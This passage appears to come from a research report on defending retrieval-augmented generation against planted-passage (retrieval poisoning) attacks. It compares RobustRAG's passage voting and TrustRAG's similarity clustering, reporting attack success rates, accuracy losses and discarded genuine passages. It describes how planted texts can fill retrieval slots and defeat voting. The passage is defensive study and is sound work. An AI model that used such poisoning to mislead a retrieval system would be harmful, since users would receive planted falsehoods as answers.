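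RobustRAG's vote among passages reduced the success rates of the seven targeted attacks on the original collection from 51–97% to 23–31%. Honest passages can't have outvoted the planted ones in most of these tests, because planted texts filled nearly all five retrieval slots. The model may have drawn on its memory when it read each text separately, which would help much less with volatile questions. Voting also lowered accuracy in a test where the retriever never returned a planted text. Ordinary RAG answered 99% of those questions correctly, while RobustRAG answered 84% correctly and declined to answer most of the rest.

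Requiring passages to agree can also conflict with other defences. TrustRAG treats clusters of similar passages as suspicious. In the collection with five correct texts added per question, it discarded 78% to 98% of the genuine passages that the retriever returned during the seven targeted attacks, apparently because they resembled one another. A system that requires several matching reports before it accepts the name of a new prime minister can't also discard reports because they match. It has to establish where each report came from. Counting websites isn't enough, because one person can run several and honest sites can repeat a false story.
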